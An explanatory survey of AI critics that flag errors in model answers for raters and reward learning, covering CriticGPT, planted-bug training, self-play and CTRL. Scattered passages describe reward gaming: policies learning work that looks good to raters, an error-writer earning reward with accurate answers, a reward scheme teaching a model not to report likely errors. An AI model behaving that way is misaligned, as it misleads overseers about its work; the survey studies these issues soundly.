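# Language model critics that locate errors for human raters and reward learning

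## What an error-finding critic does, and what it is for

In the training and testing of language models, a critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer and points out specific errors in the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model and is usually long, such as a program, a report, a translation, or a multi-step proof. The critic's output, called a critique, consists of one or more comments, each tied to a place in the answer. The more familiar automatic judge instead returns only a score or a verdict.

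Developers want such a tool mostly because of how they train language models, so the training comes first here.

### Training on ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers teach a model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. Second, they show people several answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings and gives any new answer a single number. Third, the model from the first step answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The person who judges the answers is called the rater, and the model being trained is called the policy. RLHF is now one part of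 a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers also train against automatic checks, such as running a program's tests.

The reward is usually a single score for the whole answer. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets the reward and every earlier token gets zero. Suppose an answer runs to 600 tokens and one sentence in the middle is false. The score may drop a little, but it doesn't identify the false sentence, so the algorithm has to infer the location from many other answers and their scores. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the information in a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label at one bit per answer. Cursor, a company that makes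 a code editor, had the same difficulty with coding agents, because the final reward for a long run shows that something went wrong but is a noisy guide to where.

A single overall rating can hide many separate problems in a response. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators could highlight whatever they liked or disliked in long responses, and on average they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about specific kinds of error than about which of two answers was better, although two annotators rarely marked exactly the same start and end for an error.

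Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler and harder for raters to spot as the model improved. A rater who overlooks an error gives the answer a good rating, and training then makes answers like it more common. The likely result, described in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), is models that learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss.

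### One piece of code, three kinds of output

The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained at OpenAI, largely on code into which people had put bugs on purpose. It takes a question and an answer as input and produces a text that quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. One of the examples in their paper asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution, with shorter variable names and without its error handling, comes to this:

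```
0  safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
1  full = os.path.abspath(path)
2  if not full.startswith(safe):
3      raise FileAccessError("outside /safedir")
4  return open(full, "r")
```

The function `abspath` turns a path into a complete one, and `startswith` tests whether one string begins with another. Line 2 has an error that is easy to miss. It lets `/safedir_old/keys.txt` through because that path also begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT attached its comment to this line, flagging the risk from directories with similar names and from symbolic links, which are directory entries that lead to a file somewhere else.

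People make this mistake too. OSV's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the same kind of prefix check in PyMdown Extensions, a set of add-ons for a Python text formatter. The check was meant to restrict access to the directory `docs`, but it also allowed access to `docs_internal`. The entry classes the flaw as a regression, meaning it had returned after an earlier fix.

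Critics report a finding like this in one of several formats. Applied to the code above, three common ones would look like this:

| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| Quoted passage with a comment | `full.startswith(safe)`: a matching prefix does not prove that the file is inside the directory; `/safedir_old` passes as well. |
| Record of a span | Line 2, characters 8 to 28; category: security; severity: major; reason: prefix test admits sibling directories. |
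| Number of the first wrong step | 2 |

A quoted passage with a comment suits a human reader. It leaves room for an explanation and a suggested repair, though the reader then has to judge both. CriticGPT's comment recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares whole directory names and so shuts out `/safedir_old`. Used on paths from `abspath`, however, it does nothing about symbolic links, because `abspath` does not follow them. The sample code in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* calls `realpath` first, which does follow them, and only then compares the paths. CriticGPT was right about both dangers, and the specific function it named removes one of them. (The comment did add that some "more robust method" would also serve.)

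A critic can report errors as structured records, which a program can count, compare with a person's records, or convert into rewards. Many of these records mark spans, which are continuous stretches of text containing an error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotation as a start position, an end position, a category and an optional reason. *LLMRefine* (2023) has a model list the location, type and severity of each error. Evaluators of machine translation have used human-made records like these for years, mainly under two protocols. MQM records each error's type and severity, while ESA records severity and adds a final score for the translation.

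The format in which a critic gives only a step number comes from tests of mathematical reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the critic gives the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses the same format for harder problems. The tests stop at the earliest error because it can be unclear whether the steps after it are right. If a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, for example, the later steps may be valid algebra applied to a wrong value.

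A single line number is easy to score, but an error may not have a single location, as the file function shows. The error with similar directory names is on line 2, but the one with symbolic links starts on line 1, where `abspath` leaves the link unresolved. An annotator thinking of links could reasonably answer 1. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can spread over many lines and that they did not investigate such cases.

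### With a rater and without one

A developer can show the critique to a rater, who reads it alongside the answer and filters the critic's comments before choosing a rating. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a critique prefilled by the critic, the contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often added new ones.

If the critic misses an error, the rater may still find it, though perhaps with a smaller chance than before, since raters can easily assume that a passage without comments is correct. If the critic invents an error, which is called a hallucinated critique, the rater may mark down sound work. OpenAI acknowledged that its raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading one. Nitpicks, which are true but too trivial to matter, waste the rater's time and can lower a rating more than the answer deserves. Even CriticGPT's critique of the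 file function was padded with an objection that the code opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated the severity of its other points.

The alternative is to leave out the rater and have software turn the critique directly into a training signal, such as a penalty on each marked span or a pass for any answer that draws no comments. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one piece of feedback from a model costs less than a cent. Cursor used a related approach for its coding model Composer 2.5. The company inserted a short hint at the point in a long run where the model could have done better, then trained the model to behave without the hint as it had with it.

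When the critic supplies the reward, no person corrects its mistakes before they affect the policy. A wrong answer gets the full reward if the critic misses the error. The critic can also report an error that isn't there, which penalizes the policy for correct work. If rewards are assigned to individual spans, that penalty falls on a correct passage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls a wrong solution that earns a reward a false positive and a correct one that earns none a false negative. These terms describe the reward rather than the critic's error reports, so a false positive means that the critic missed an error.

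The damage from a critic's mistakes seems to depend less on their number than on their pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers used for training. It found that random mistakes mostly slowed learning, while wrong passes that the policy could learn to trigger did more harm and could stall training or make it collapse. Most of this evidence concerns checkers that pass or fail a whole answer, so applying it to critics that mark spans is a plausible inference. A critic that consistently misses one kind of bug does not discourage the policy from writing such bugs, and may encourage more of them. A policy can exploit this kind of consistent bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while data from models has little noise and a lot of bias.

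### Recall and precision

The standard measure of missed errors is recall, the share of real errors that the critic finds. For invented errors, it is precision, the share of reported errors that are real. If an answer contains 4 real errors and the critic reports 6 errors, 3 of them real, the critic's recall is 75% (3 out of 4) and its precision is 50% (3 out of 6).

Now add a rater who, working alone, finds 2 of the 4 and reports nothing false. What the pair can find depends on the overlap. Between them they have 3 + 2 errors, less any that both found. If one of the rater's two is the error that the critic missed, the overlap is 1 and the pair can reach all 4. If both of the rater's finds are already on the critic's list, the pair has 3, however carefully the rater reads the comments. The rater's handling of the 3 false reports matters just as much:

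| Reviewer | Real errors | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% |
| Rater alone | 2 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Pair at best: rater adds the missing error and rejects every false report | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Rater adds the missing error but accepts every comment | 4 | 3 | 100% | 57% |
| Rater accepts every comment and looks no further | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% |

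In the last row the rater contributes nothing, and the developer is paying a person to copy out the critic's list.

Neither recall nor precision is very informative alone. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that longer critiques also contained more hallucinated problems and nitpicks. A developer can therefore trade precision for recall by making the critic report more problems. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Precision also doesn't penalize nitpicks, because they are true and count as real problems, so the researchers asked raters about them separately.

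A critic's span may only partly overlap an annotator's, so Kasner and colleagues give credit by the character. If an annotator marked the 21 characters of `full.startswith(safe)` and the critic marked all 29 characters of line 2, the critic's recall is 100% and its precision is 21/29, or 72%. Their stricter version gives credit only if the category matches too.

### The evidence and its questions

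Measuring a critic's recall requires knowing how many errors an answer contains, and for a long answer by a strong model, often nobody knows. Researchers have several ways around this, but these methods measure different things.

In planted-error studies, researchers insert errors into an answer, so they know where the errors are and can measure how often a critic catches errors of that sort. Expert-labelled tests use natural errors, which a policy made by itself, and measure whether a critic can locate the errors that specialists located. Studies of agreement with human annotators measure whether a critic marks the same spans as people do, which is useful to know even where the people disagree among themselves.

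Trials with raters measure whether critiques change what people find. In OpenAI's 2022 study, people looked for a flaw that a writer had hidden in a summary, and reading critiques raised the share who spotted it from 27% to 45%. Deployed systems, mostly automatic code reviewers, show whether working programmers act on the comments. Scaling studies test whether critics keep up as the models they review get stronger.

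Training runs address the underlying question of whether a policy turns out better when critiques help produce its rewards. McAleese and colleagues described the ideal test as comparing final policies trained with and without a critic helping the raters. They judged this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy.

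## Training critics on errors planted on purpose

A developer could train a critic with RLHF, as with a chatbot, by having it write several critiques of each ordinary answer and paying people to rank the critiques. But the raters mostly don't know what a good critique should have found. If a critique claims that some obscure library function fails on empty input, the rater may have no way to check. If every critique misses a serious bug, the rater may well miss it too and rank the critiques on other things, which McAleese and colleagues worried would include style. They also pointed out that many answers contain no serious error, so critiques of those answers give the critic little practice at catching one.

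To make critiques easier to judge, the researchers first had errors planted in the answers. A person who has just put a bug into a program knows where it is and what it does, and can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. The contractors who rated critiques agreed with one another much more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When they compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better.

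### CriticGPT's training, step by step

CriticGPT dates from June 2024, which makes it an old system, but its training shows plainly what planting involves. McAleese and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's answer was correct:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor edited the last line to introduce a bug:

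```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

Both versions return `[[], [], []]` when *n* is 3, so printing the result doesn't show the difference between them. The original builds three separate lists, while the edited version builds one list and refers to it three times. If a user stores the result as `x` and runs `x[0].append(7)`, `x` becomes `[[7], [], []]` with the original and `[[7], [7], [7]]` with the edited version.

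The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review, explaining that the expression creates several references to the same list, so a change made through one shows up in all of them. This description later served as both the reference for judging critiques and a critique itself.

Before submitting the bug, the contractor ran a current critic on the edited code. OpenAI required the critic to miss the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic caught it in all three, the contractor was supposed to think of a trickier bug. Researchers call this adversarial collection because people choose the examples to defeat a particular model.

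Even a bug that the critic usually catches can pass the rule. If the critic catches a bug with probability *p* in each of three independent samples, it misses at least once with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that it catches half the time therefore passes in 87.5% of attempts, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes in 27%. OpenAI also didn't strictly enforce the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that adversarial collection made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. During the project, they twice replaced the critic that contractors tested against, so some of the bugs had got past ChatGPT and others had got past an early CriticGPT.

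With the list bug in place, the same contractor compared four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description. In the illustration, one critique complains that `n_lists` is not a very descriptive name, which is a nitpick. A good critique would quote `[[]] * n` and explain the shared references. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. (Contractors tended to be generous to their own descriptions, compared with people who rated them afresh, but occasionally preferred a model's.)

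Next, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict only the overall quality rankings. For the edited `n_lists`, it should learn to score the critique about shared references higher than the complaint about the name. Catching the planted bug therefore counted only as much as it affected the contractor's overall ranking. It presumably did affect the ranking most of the time when the contractor had planted the bug a few minutes earlier.

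As is usual in RLHF, the last training step was reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family, with PPO (proximal policy optimization). When OpenAI used the finished critic, it usually added a search procedure that generates many candidate comments and keeps the best-scoring combination.

Some of the training data had no planted bugs. Dividing the total length by the average length the paper gives for each group yields about 7,300 edited answers and 5,700 unedited ones. These counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the edited share as the large majority, though the edited answers were longer and make up over 60% of the text.

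### What CriticGPT caught without a person's help

OpenAI held back some of the planted bugs for testing and compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and they could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT when simply prompted to write a critique. Other contractors, who didn't know where each critique came from, preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

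McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why people caught fewer bugs than the models. The main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some bugs. Since critiques with more comments catch more bugs, part of the critic's lead probably reflects how much contractors are willing to write in 50 minutes. The researchers also thought it was surely possible to find people who would outperform the models.

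CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural bugs, where contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The paper reports 69% confidence intervals for these figures, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals. A 95% interval for the comparison with humans would run from about 58% to 67%, so the preference is real but not overwhelming.

The preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's on natural bugs does not show that CriticGPT found more of the bugs, because OpenAI attributed part of that preference to fewer nitpicks and invented problems. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on these bugs. However, OpenAI had used more compute to train ChatGPT, and CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained with resources closer to its own. This comparison is the paper's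 clearest sign that training on mostly planted bugs carries over to natural ones.

To measure the benefit of critic training, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes. They plotted how often each missed a planted bug against the compute used in pre-training, the early phase in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer bugs, with or without critic training. The researchers extended ChatGPT's curve to the trained critic's miss rate and estimated that prompted ChatGPT would need around 30 times more pre-training compute to do as well.

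The paper calls the extrapolation naive, and there are two more reasons to treat the figure of 30 as rough. It comes from tests on planted bugs, the kind the critic was trained on. Contractors also chose many of those bugs because ChatGPT missed them, which may make the test somewhat harder for ChatGPT than a neutral one would be. Bugs chosen because an early CriticGPT missed them have the opposite effect, and the paper doesn't show which effect is larger.

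OpenAI also trained critics only on unedited code, and they did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected that the rankings were the cause, since people agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to refer to, and inconsistent rankings produce a worse reward model. That explanation is plausible. The result on natural bugs matters more, because a critic trained without planted bugs would be expected to do badly on planted ones. But GPT-4 did the judging in this experiment instead of contractors, and the paper gives no figures for it. If OpenAI didn't replace the planted-bug data, the critic also trained on fewer than half as many answers, which could explain some of the gap.

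### Planted errors and the errors models make

The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low, pointing out a clear problem. They were easier for people to find than the planted bugs, and less severe, as expected of bugs that a person had already caught. Neither set includes natural errors that raters overlook, which are the ones critics are most needed for. OpenAI got closer to those by running the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of answers rated flawless.

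So some of the skill transferred, but McAleese and colleagues noticed that the trained critic, when used without the search procedure, had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The reward would be expected to have this effect. If contractors seldom plant a certain kind of bug, a comment about that kind rarely matches the planted bug, so the critic earns little reward for making it.

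The material was narrow in other ways. Edited answers averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% of them had 660 or fewer. The code was in a single block, with no other files to consult, and a contractor could insert each bug with a small edit and describe it in a few sentences. The list bug is typical in that a reader can show the whole error by pointing to `[[]] * n`. OpenAI later said that CriticGPT had influenced its methods but was built for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment.

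*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison of bug sources, keeping the programming tasks the same and changing only where the bugs come from. In one version of the test, annotators planted one to four small edits in a correct program. In two others, the researchers asked a model to solve the task and kept an attempt that ran but failed at least one test. One example task is to analyze the sums of an array's rows. The annotator's bug changes a parameter of the analysis and how the plot looks. Both models' bugs come from summing the array in the wrong direction, which looks like a misreading of the request.

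A 7-billion-parameter model trained to repair bugs fixed 63.7% of the planted ones, but only 8.7% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 12.6% of those made by a stronger model, gpt-oss-20b. Natural errors were much harder than planted ones here, the reverse of what OpenAI found, probably because OpenAI's natural bugs were ones that a person had noticed, whereas tests identified these. Repair is also a different task from criticism. To repair a planted bug, the model only has to undo an edit to a correct program, whereas a model's own failed attempt may need rewriting throughout. The repair model had also started out as the same Qwen model that had failed those tasks.

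*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could close the gap by making planted errors look like natural ones. The researchers tried hard to make the errors realistic, choosing the types by studying what similar models got wrong. The tasks were simple, such as four-digit multiplication, where a correct line of working might add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The researchers changed the result to 106,252, inserted a line admitting a mistake, and then gave the correct sum. They trained small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to produce the admission and the correction.

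Each test cut off a worked solution just after its first error and checked whether the model's next line flagged a mistake. The natural errors came from a counterpart of each model that was trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

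The planted errors were realistic in form. For multiplication, when the researchers drew 10,000 planted versions of a step that a model had got wrong, the model's exact wrong line was among them in over 95% of cases. But planted errors are placed at random, while natural ones occur in contexts where the particular model tends to make mistakes and probably takes the wrong line to be correct. Even when a model did recognize its mistake, it often repeated the same wrong line.

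This experiment tested models that checked their own work after training on fixed examples, so it doesn't show that separate critics trained by reinforcement learning fail in the same way. A critic from a different model family may not share the policy's blind spots, but CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study and could easily have shared some.

Other evidence favours planted errors. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which presents a critic for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, compared training on invented wrong actions with training on actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong. The invented actions produced a clearly better critic. A natural error is only useful for training if it is labelled correctly. When another model supplies the labels, knowing for certain that an action is wrong may matter more than whether the error is realistic.

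### Letting programs and models do the planting

A simple program can also plant bugs, and contractors are slow and expensive. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) takes reference solutions to MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and changes each in one place by swapping a comparison, shifting an index by one, or dropping a condition. It keeps only the changed versions that fail a test the original passes. This produced 7,358 bugs from 726 exercises without anyone writing a description.

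The model in this study either labels a program correct or gives a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong, instead of writing a critique. Software runs the input through the buggy program and the original, so the reward can be computed without a rater. Half of the training programs are correct, because a model trained only on buggy code can learn to label every program buggy.

The sizes of the rewards matter as well. In this set-up, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for declaring a program correct, whether or not it is, *r* for a valid counterexample, and nothing for a failed one. If *r* is 1, attempting a counterexample has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 30%. Below that, calling the program correct has the higher expected reward, even if the program is almost certainly buggy. A badly chosen reward can therefore teach the model not to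 report likely errors, even though planting errors gives the developer reliable labels.

An altered reasoning step may still happen to be true, so a planted error needs to be checked. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) corrupts one step in a chain of symbolic logic, uses an automatic prover to recompute everything after it, and confirms that the corrupted step is the first invalid one, for instance by testing that it no longer follows from the steps before. The error then spreads through the chain as it would in a real argument, but its starting point is known. The method only works for reasoning that an automatic prover can handle.

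In larger programs, language models now plant the bugs, mostly to train agents that repair code. These agents have to find a bug before they can fix it, so the results are indirectly relevant to critics. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to plant and to repair bugs in whole repositories. When they simply prompted it to introduce a bug, it settled into trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and these were the least useful for training. Deleting substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining deletions with reversals of past changes to the project worked best.

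Wei and colleagues also addressed the single-place problem. They required each bug to touch a minimum number of files, then restored the files one at a time. They discarded the bug if restoring any file didn't make at least one failing test pass, because that file was unrelated to the bug. After training, the model resolved 10.4 percentage points more of the real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8 points more in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Those issues are described in ordinary language, and this training included no such descriptions.

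Their most interesting bugs came from the model's own failed repairs. When the model tried to fix a planted bug and got it wrong, the researchers set the faulty result as a new problem. Nobody planted the new error, but tests establish that something is wrong. BugPilot, an earlier system they describe, gets similar bugs by asking agents to add features to a program and collecting the cases where this unintentionally breaks existing tests. Using such errors addresses much of the objection about realism, at least for code with good tests. But they come without the kind of description that made CriticGPT's critiques easy to rank, in which a contractor said what was wrong and where.

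*BuggyMLE* (2026) plants 1, 5 or 10 bugs across the modules of a machine-learning project. One bug adds random noise to the final predictions but doesn't affect the validation scores, the usual measure of progress. The trained agent inspected the submission code, while the untrained model kept responding to random variation in the validation scores. In a project with five bugs, the trained agent fixed all five. However, these are separate bugs that an agent can fix one at a time, unlike a single bug spread across several places.

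Spreading planted bugs beyond a single line may matter less than it seems. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained models only on single-line bugs, rewarding small, verified edits as well as passing tests. The models then resolved more issues in full repositories, with smaller patches. Rewarding models only for passing tests inadvertently taught them to treat correct code as buggy.

### Critics trained against an error-writer

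A fixed set of planted errors gets easier to find as the critic improves. OpenAI dealt with this by having its contractors try to plant errors that newer critics would miss, and McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the errors. The next step is to train the error-writer and the critic against each other, which is called self-play.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic on planted errors in mathematical reasoning. An error-writing model, called a sneaky generator, takes a correct step in a solution and rewrites it as a wrong one. To check that the change matters, another model tries to finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers keep the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The critic then reads the altered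 step. If it reports the error, the critic's reward is +1 and the error-writer's is −1. If it misses the error, the rewards swap.

The check discards any error from which the solving model sometimes recovers, so the critic's training is biased toward fatal errors and includes few harmless slips. Because the check is indirect, it could also count a valid step as an error if the step is so unhelpful that the solver never finishes. The method relies on human labels too, since both models first learned from PRM800K, a large collection of solution steps that people had labelled as right or wrong.

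Chen and colleagues tested the critic on steps from models' own solutions, with labels from human annotators and equal numbers of right and wrong steps, so that guessing scores 50%. On ProcessBench, average accuracy rose from 70.8% before self-play to 77.7% after two rounds. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose critiques they had used to prepare the critic scored 75.2% with no extra training. For two other tests the paper separates wrong steps from correct ones:

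| Test | Stage | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before self-play | 74.2% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| PRM800K | After two rounds | 76.9% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | Before self-play | 64.0% | 45.9% | 54.9% |
| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 52.8% | 68.2% | 60.5% |

Most of the improvement came from accepting correct steps more often. On DeltaBench, which contains long reasoning from newer models, the critic objected less to correct work but also caught fewer natural errors than the earlier version did.

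*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find claims that a source document doesn't support. The error-writer gets a larger reward for errors that are harder to catch. The critic reads each planted error ten times, and the reward is 1 minus the fraction of readings in which it catches the error, so an error caught in 3 of the 10 readings gives a reward of 0.7. The reward is zero if the critic always catches the error, and also if it never does, since the planted text may not be an error.

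This precaution was not enough. The error-writer learned to earn a high reward by writing accurate answers, which the critic had trouble calling wrong. The researchers then required each planted error either to lack the known correct answer or to name something found in neither the document nor the question. They also had to penalize refusals and empty answers, which these conditions did not exclude. When they inspected answers by hand, 9 of 10 contained a real error with these safeguards, compared with none of 10 without the two conditions. The samples are tiny, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

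RAGTruth is a set of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. Three rounds of self-play raised the critic's recall on it from 63.1% to 72.4%, so the critic did learn to catch more natural errors. Precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%, and F1, which combines the two, rose from 70.1 to 74.3. These scores measure only whether the critic flagged answers that contained errors, not whether it marked the right words. The training had the same limitation. The small model that wrote the errors couldn't reliably mark their locations, so Yang and colleagues rewarded the critic only for judging the whole answer correctly. Their method can produce an endless supply of errors, but without the known locations that are a main reason for planting them.

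Both projects found that training a critic against a weak error-writer can make the critic worse. Chen and colleagues' improved error-writer got past their improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and a second round of training with this pairing lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Pairing the error-writer with the older critic, which it got past 32.5% of the time, gave the final accuracy of 77.7%. In a separate test with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues kept the error-writer fixed for two rounds. The critic's average score on 11 human-labelled tests rose from 82.5 to 83.3, then fell to 73.6. With an error-writer that kept learning, the score reached 84.4.

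A strong opponent can instead drift toward unrealistic bugs. Choi and colleagues let a single model write bugs and repair them. Its success on realistic bugs improved at first and then declined, most of all on bugs that people had planted or edited. The model was getting better at repairing its own bugs, which were becoming increasingly odd. Tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not whether anyone would break it that way. *SWE-growth* (2026) starts its bug-writer on examples built from resolved issues in real projects, which should help keep its bugs plausible.

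As a remedy, Choi and colleagues collected 900 realistic reference bugs, some planted and some from models' own failures. They gave the bug-writer a bonus for writing bugs that resembled the reference bugs, which they also mixed into the repair training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% with ordinary self-play to 36.1%, and as few as 50 reference bugs brought some improvement. Most of the gain was on models' natural errors, which came from two sources. The repair rate rose from 8.7% on one and 12.6% on the other to 21.3% on both. On bugs planted by people, it rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of fewer than two programs out of 127. When the reference set held only planted bugs, the repair rate on natural errors stayed below 12%.

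## Training critics by whether their criticism improves the answer

A developer can train a critic by giving its critique to a model, having the model revise the answer, and rewarding the critic if the revision is correct. The developer needs only a way to check answers, such as a program's tests or a known result. Unlike training on planted errors, this method doesn't require knowing in advance what a good critique should mention, so the critic can learn from natural errors.

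For a task *x*, an answer *y* and a critique *c*, the reward is the expected correctness of the revised answer *y′*:

```
reward(c) = E[ R(y′) ],   with y′ drawn from π(· | x, y, c)
```

*R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and π is the reviser, the model that rewrites the answer after reading the critique. The reward is therefore the probability that the reviser gets the answer right given this critique. Developers estimate this probability from one or a few revisions. In *RL4F* (2023), an early example, the reviser was a fixed copy of GPT-3.

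### One problem through the loop

The work that set the pattern for code is CTRL, a method that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The critic started out as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and an unchanged copy of that model wrote and revised the programs. In one of their examples, the first program misuses a heap, a partly sorted list. Here is a simpler, made-up problem with the same kind of mistake. The function should report the *k*-th smallest number so far each time a new number arrives:

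```
def kth_smallest(nums, k):
    heap, out = [], []
    for n in nums:
        heapq.heappush(heap, n)
        out.append(heap[k-1] if len(heap) >= k else None)
    return out
```

A heap guarantees only that its first element is the smallest. With *k* = 2 and the numbers 1, 3, 2, the heap ends up as `[1, 3, 2]`, so the function finishes by reporting 3 instead of 2. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of this program, and the reviser acts on each one separately:

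| Critique | Revision | Unit tests | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `heap[k-1]` need not be the k-th smallest; keep the k smallest numbers in a max-heap and read its top | Does this | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| `heap[k-1]` need not be the k-th smallest | Reads `heap[k]` instead | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| The loop crashes on an empty list; start again with something simpler | Sorts all the numbers each time | Pass | 1 | +1 |
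| The program is correct | No change | Fail | 0 | −1 |

CTRL computes the relative score with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.5, from each critique's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, also 0.5. The update then makes critiques with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all four revisions had passed, or all had failed, the critic would have learned nothing from this program.

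The critique that reports a crash on an empty list is wrong, because the function returns an empty list. The training update still favours that critique and penalizes the accurate remark that came without a fix. A critique can earn a high reward by being useful to one particular model, even if it is false or a person could not have used it.

### What CTRL achieved

Before the reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques that the model had written with the test results in front of it. They then tested it on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of the problems, after one revision:

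| Critic | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL, fine-tuned only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL, full training | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The trained critic fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o but did better overall because it broke fewer working ones. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the share of problems solved to 16.24%. The critic also helped when GPT-4o revised the programs on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained Qwen model (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

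Each CTRL critique ends with a verdict on whether the program is correct. The F1 score for these verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with fine-tuning, which drew on test results, and then to 69.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful revisions. Almost all of the critic's improvement at judging programs therefore came from fine-tuning.

### Critics that are too cautious or too eager

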